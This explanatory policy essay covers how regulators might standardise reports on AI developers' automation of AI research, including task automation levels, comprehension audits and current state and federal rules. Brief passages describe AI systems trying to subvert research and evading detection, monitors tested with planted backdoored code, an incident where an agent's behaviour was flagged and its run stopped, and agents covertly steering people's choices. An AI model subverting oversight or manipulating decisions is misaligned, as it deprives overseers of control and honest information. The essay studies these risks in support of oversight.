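Basel's floor shows how a rule for comparability can remove distinctions. If the standard method gives two banks $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and their own models give $55 billion and $70 billion, the floor requires both to use $72.5 billion. Their ratios become easier to compare but no longer reflect the difference between the banks' own estimates. This is an improvement if the difference came from optimistic modelling, but it discards real information if the difference came from safer loans. The Basel Committee's *The regulatory framework* (2013) had already opened a discussion of how to balance risk sensitivity, simplicity and comparability.

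AI developers might stop publishing anything a reporting template doesn't require. OpenAI chose to describe how its security restrictions moved computing power from one class of model to others, which few officials would have thought to request. If the law required ten figures, a company's lawyers might advise against publishing an eleventh, because it could lead to questions or contradict one of the ten. Staff who prepare the required figures also have less time to investigate new ones.

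There is little evidence that a common template would lead firms to disclose less, since none exists yet for AI research automation. Firms also withdraw information without one. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pretraining, and that the EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure. That requirement restores part of the information companies had stopped reporting voluntarily.

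### Burden and trade secrets

Chan and colleagues rated fourteen possible measures by how feasible they are to collect and how commercially sensitive the results would be. Seven of them show the range:

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models on AI research tasks | High | Low | Models quickly solve nearly all the tasks |
| Staff surveys on productivity | High | Low | Answers are subjective |
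| Share of research spending that goes on computing power | High | Moderate | Chip prices also affect it |
| How firms distribute computing power | Moderate to high | High | Firms may categorise uses differently |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate it |
| Defects in AI's work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Firms may define defects and human review differently |
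| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | AI systems may evade detection |

Only the first two of the fourteen measures are both highly feasible and low in sensitivity. A regulator that wanted to avoid conflict with firms could build its standard from these, but it would depend on tests that go out of date and on surveys of the kind METR found uninformative. The measures that bear most directly on whether people still control the research are harder to collect, and firms would be more reluctant to share them.

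The financial cost would be small for a large developer, since firms already keep detailed records of computing power, staff and research spending. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. At that rate, assessing five developers twice a year would require between five and six people working full time. Finding enough qualified and independent people would be harder than paying them. Reporting would be a bigger burden for small firms. If it takes one full-time employee, that is 2% of the workforce at a company of 50 and 0.02% at a company of 5,000.

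Trade secrets are a more serious problem. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. A rival could learn a lot from a standard report that contained all this. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it found that some of the evidence Anthropic redacted was hard even to describe without revealing it.

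A standard could require only the conclusion, such as an acceleration factor of 2, which would expose few secrets. But this would make false precision worse, because readers would have a number without the evidence they need to judge how far to trust it.

### Which costs come from the standard itself

Even if a regulator kept every figure confidential and attached no penalty to any of them, officials would still have to agree on definitions, firms would still have to collect the data, and both would have to start again when a measure became obsolete. Penalties make the standard more expensive to apply and slower to change, because firms that could lose money over a figure want a detailed rulebook and a right of appeal.

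Gaming depends much more on how the regulator uses the figures than on whether they follow a common standard. A bank gains from a low risk weight because the weight determines how much capital it needs, but a developer has little to gain from lowering an acceleration figure that leads only to a conversation with an official. Publication creates some incentive to distort the figure even without a penalty, but often the incentive is to raise it, since a firm may want to impress customers and recruits. Legal consequences would also cause much of the loss of information, because a firm has less reason to withhold an extra figure that nobody can use against it.

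False precision is present in any estimate, but it does the most harm when someone ranks the firms or compares a figure with a sharp limit. An official who sees 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1 with their ranges can conclude that all three firms have probably accelerated and leave the order open. If the law imposes a duty at 2, the same official has to treat the firms at 1.9 and 2.1 differently, even though the gap between them is much smaller than the uncertainty. Keeping the figures private doesn't solve this problem for a uniform threshold.

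Most of the risk to trade secrets comes from publishing the figures, although a regulator's files can also leak. Britain once kept hospital comparisons private, though not to protect trade secrets. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe confidential audits of deaths after heart surgery and around birth that compared hospitals without naming them. By 1996 they thought it seemed inevitable that named hospitals' results would be published, and Scotland had already begun publishing them. They also noted that the media tended to rank institutions as soon as data appeared. A regulator that publishes comparable figures for AI developers should therefore expect newspapers to rank the firms, even if it publishes no ranking itself.

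## Rules that ask for partial comparability

A regulator can avoid some of these drawbacks by standardising only part of the measurement. It could set the terms firms use, the questions they answer, how they handle a change of method or which body judges them, and leave the rest to each firm. Existing laws mostly standardise less than this.

### A shared list of tasks and levels

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Its tasks are too broad for AI research. The first task for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, for running things, covers monitoring training runs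 and keeping large clusters of chips working and finished models available to users.

Epoch AI rates each task on a scale that others have since labelled AL0 to AL5:

| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but the work doesn't change |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
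| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the results |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

The same task can be at different levels in different firms. For example, the loss in a training run might jump overnight. At an AL3 firm, an agent finds a corrupted batch of data and drafts the commands to restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, but the engineer on call decides how far back to go and restarts the run. At an AL4 firm, the engineer has already told the agent to keep the run healthy, so the agent finds the bad batch and restarts the run from a saved copy itself. The next morning, the engineer reads the log and approves the restart.

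Many real cases would fall between the two. If the agent does all the work but waits for the engineer to click a button, one rater may judge that the engineer made the decision and another that the engineer approved an output. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are quite subjective. To find out how subjective, a regulator could give raters from each firm the same fifty work records and publish how often they agree.

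A firm's score also depends on how finely it divides its work, which a common task list would fix. Epoch AI's rule is to split a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. Averaging the levels is still risky, because they are ordered labels, not quantities. A firm with half its tasks at AL1 and half at AL5 has the same average as one with every task at AL3, although only the first has handed any tasks over to AI completely.

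The list may also go out of date, because it describes how people do research now. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise findings, which agents may not need if they can share results in other ways. Memo-writing could then stay at a low level of automation for years because nobody does it any more, while the research around it became fully automated.

Anthropic already uses the levels, and OpenAI already uses the task categories. If both reported a level for every task, officials could compare them task by task, and neither would have to give up its current metrics. The less their raters agreed on how to assign levels, the less reliable the comparison would be.

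A common format can be useful even before labs share any data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that labs start tracking research automation internally in standardised formats, so that they could share the results if coordination became necessary. The report predicts that individual labs will hesitate, because a lab that goes first has to worry about its competitors, regulators and reputation.

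### A minimum that every firm reports

A shared vocabulary doesn't require anyone to report. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's standards centre for AI, to set a minimum standard. Developers would report against it confidentially to the government, in their public safety reports, or both, and independent assessors would check the reports. Developers could still publish other metrics.

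The proposed standard would include automation levels for each category of task. Pistillo and colleagues prefer these to aggregate shares because an aggregate share may not show that AI already leads a line of research from start to finish. Suppose a firm has ten lines of research, each consisting of the same ten tasks, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, while people do most of the work. Or it might lead all ten tasks in one line, such as making training code run faster, and 16 of the 90 tasks in the other lines. The firm would report 26% in both cases, but in the second, agents already take one kind of improvement from idea to result while people only supervise.

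Levels for each task category may not reveal whether AI leads every task in a line of research. AI could lead two or three of the ten instances of each task whether those instances are concentrated in a few lines of research or spread across many, and the category figures would be the same. This is why Pistillo and colleagues want firms to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A flag is easier to compare than a percentage, but firms would need a common definition of a line of research. Otherwise, a company could avoid flagging anything by defining its lines so broadly that people still led at least one task in each.

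Several of the other proposed measures concern human review. In one, testers plant flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors catch 90% and the reviewers catch a fifth of the rest, 8% get through. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds. AI developers' percentages would be comparable only if the flaws were equally hard to spot, so one body would have to design them for every firm.

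Response times need less standardising, because every developer measures time in the same units. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A regulator could ask every developer for the same three intervals. Long delays would suggest that reviewers were overwhelmed. At 50 reviews a week, which is about Anthropic's normal rate, clearing 5,000 flags from an incident would take almost two years, though a firm could presumably work faster in an emergency.

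Firms would also list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run. These lists would be self-reported, and formal approval may mean little. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers covertly assigned each AI agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of people who chose the same option without an agent, but it still supports the proposal to plant flawed recommendations and count those that people reject.

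### Fixed baselines and restated figures

A lighter rule would let each firm keep its own metric but require it to declare the metric and baseline in advance, keep its method constant, and restate its old figures whenever the method changes. Firms would all follow the same procedure but report in different units. Similarly, under international accounting rules, a company that changes an accounting policy normally has to restate the earlier figures it shows for comparison.

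A rule requiring developers to recount earlier figures when they change methods would have shown how much of the jump in Anthropic's code multiple, from 8 to over 45 in one quarter, was growth rather than a change in counting. If the company had recounted the earlier quarter by the later method and got 30, for example, the multiple would have grown by a factor of about 1.5.

A firm can restate its old figures only if it has kept what it needs to recalculate them. Rating February's work with a new rater requires February's records, so the rule would have to require firms to store logs and keep old models available for testing. If a firm can't recalculate an old figure, it can run the old and new methods side by side and scale the old figure by the ratio of their results, but this assumes that the ratio was the same when the old figure was recorded. Suppose an old tool recorded 50 hours of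 agent time last year and 100 this year. A new tool also counts subagents, which nobody used last year, and records 200 hours this year. Multiplying last year's 50 by two gives 100, so agent time appears to have doubled when it actually quadrupled.

A firm could also time a change of method to keep its figure below a trigger. The regulator could require the firm to report figures from both the old and new methods for a year, and use the higher figure until an outsider had approved the change.

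These rules would keep each firm's figures comparable over time, but not with other firms' figures. They would also require much less work than a common metric, because no firm would have to reorganise its records around a rival's definitions.

### One assessor at several firms

Instead of standardising metrics, a regulator could have the same assessors examine several firms, as METR did in its pilot with four developers. The assessors would ask every firm the same question, such as whether staff could still stop a harmful experiment in time, and judge the answers by the same standard, even if they relied on logs at one firm and interviews at another.

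That advantage disappears if each developer hires a different assessor. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. But if one organisation is strict and another lenient, two equally careful firms will get different verdicts. The state could measure this by having two organisations assess the same firm without consulting each other. If their verdicts differed as much as verdicts on different firms usually do, they would not be a sound basis for ranking developers.

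Common working conditions for assessors would help somewhat. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. But it doesn't require access to the development process or the people involved, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. An assessor of automated research would need both.

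### What current and proposed rules require

*California SB 53* (2025) declares that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers is necessary, but the duties it imposes are looser. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Two firms could both comply with explanations that had no metric in common. The law does standardise the definition of a catastrophic risk, as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it gives every developer 15 days to report a critical incident.

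New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. These rules, too, rely mainly on what companies report about themselves.

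The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require similar safety frameworks nationally. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers and provide for independent verification organisations. They conclude that existing and proposed rules "largely stop short" of requiring specific information about how far firms have handed research to AI.

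Pistillo and colleagues cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, as a sign of interest in letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Such evaluators could study a company's automation, but a company can let them in without reporting comparable figures or publishing its own account, so in that respect the Accord asks for neither.

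| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The firm's own account |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | The firm's own account |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | The firm's own account |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | The firm's own account, with outside verification |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Neither; interest in outside evaluators |
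| California's new recommendations | Proposal, November 2026 | Automation levels, which could become comparable figures |

The proposal in the last row comes closest to requiring a common figure. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Whether the results would be comparable depends on details that legislators haven't settled, such as who rates the tasks, which task list they use, and whether firms report every task or only a total. If the law fixed the scale but left these details to developers, officials would receive figures that only looked comparable.

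The agency also recommends independent testing throughout development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

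The agency does not want a cap yet. *Newsom*, a campaign page from AI Special Session, says the state could impose a cap once automated research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign wants the cap to start now because it fears that waiting until the danger is clear may be too late.

### How much automation is too much

Neither the agency nor its critics can get the answer from a chart of automation levels, no matter how comparable the levels are. Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection to automation metrics in general, asking "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" They also quote a researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it.

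Sarma and colleagues do give a number, suggesting that planners who assume advanced AI is a long way off should revise that assumption if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. This threshold is a reason to rethink plans rather than a safety limit, but it is still hard to apply. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic was therefore about halfway to the threshold if "substantially" means AL4, and far past it if it means AL3.

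Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether staff understand the work instead. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors embedded at a developer pick a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the firm trains its models. They study it and then question the people responsible at short notice. Staff may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. For every important aspect of the research, at least one of them must show adequate understanding, which they must have had when they did the work. Between them, they must know the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and the findings fairly well. They do not have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

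Auditors grade the result as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the firm must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until its staff close the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals to face discipline, partly because fear would encourage people to cheat.

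Auditors would check only a sample. If a share *f* of a firm's work would fail and the auditors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of the work is failing, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% is failing, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A firm that passes all 17 audits could still have a failure rate as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Small samples would also be a poor basis for ranking firms, because the difference between two failures in 17 at one firm and four in 17 at another could easily be chance.

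To show that human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues analysed code review in open-source AI projects, covering 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other changes. This suggests that attention is declining, but AI also tends to write longer code, which lowers comments per line when the same change takes more lines. The share of changes without detectable AI use that got any human review stayed at roughly 80%, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. Frontier labs may also review their code quite differently from open-source projects.

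The audits would give a regulator something to act on that an automation level doesn't. Firms would pass or fail on whether their staff can explain their work, so a firm at AL4 could pass while one at AL2 fails. The audits would not detect a firm moving dangerously fast with research its staff understood, or show whether a model was safe. Someone would also still have to decide what counts as adequate understanding and how many failures should shut down a unit's releases. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on California's recommendations, so legislators there may well hear more about the idea.

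No frontier developer has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues want to start with a pilot that has no binding consequences. They also want auditors to calibrate their grades against one another. Calibration matters more here than agreement on any metric, because without it a failed audit could halt one firm's release while a rival whose staff understood just as little carried on.
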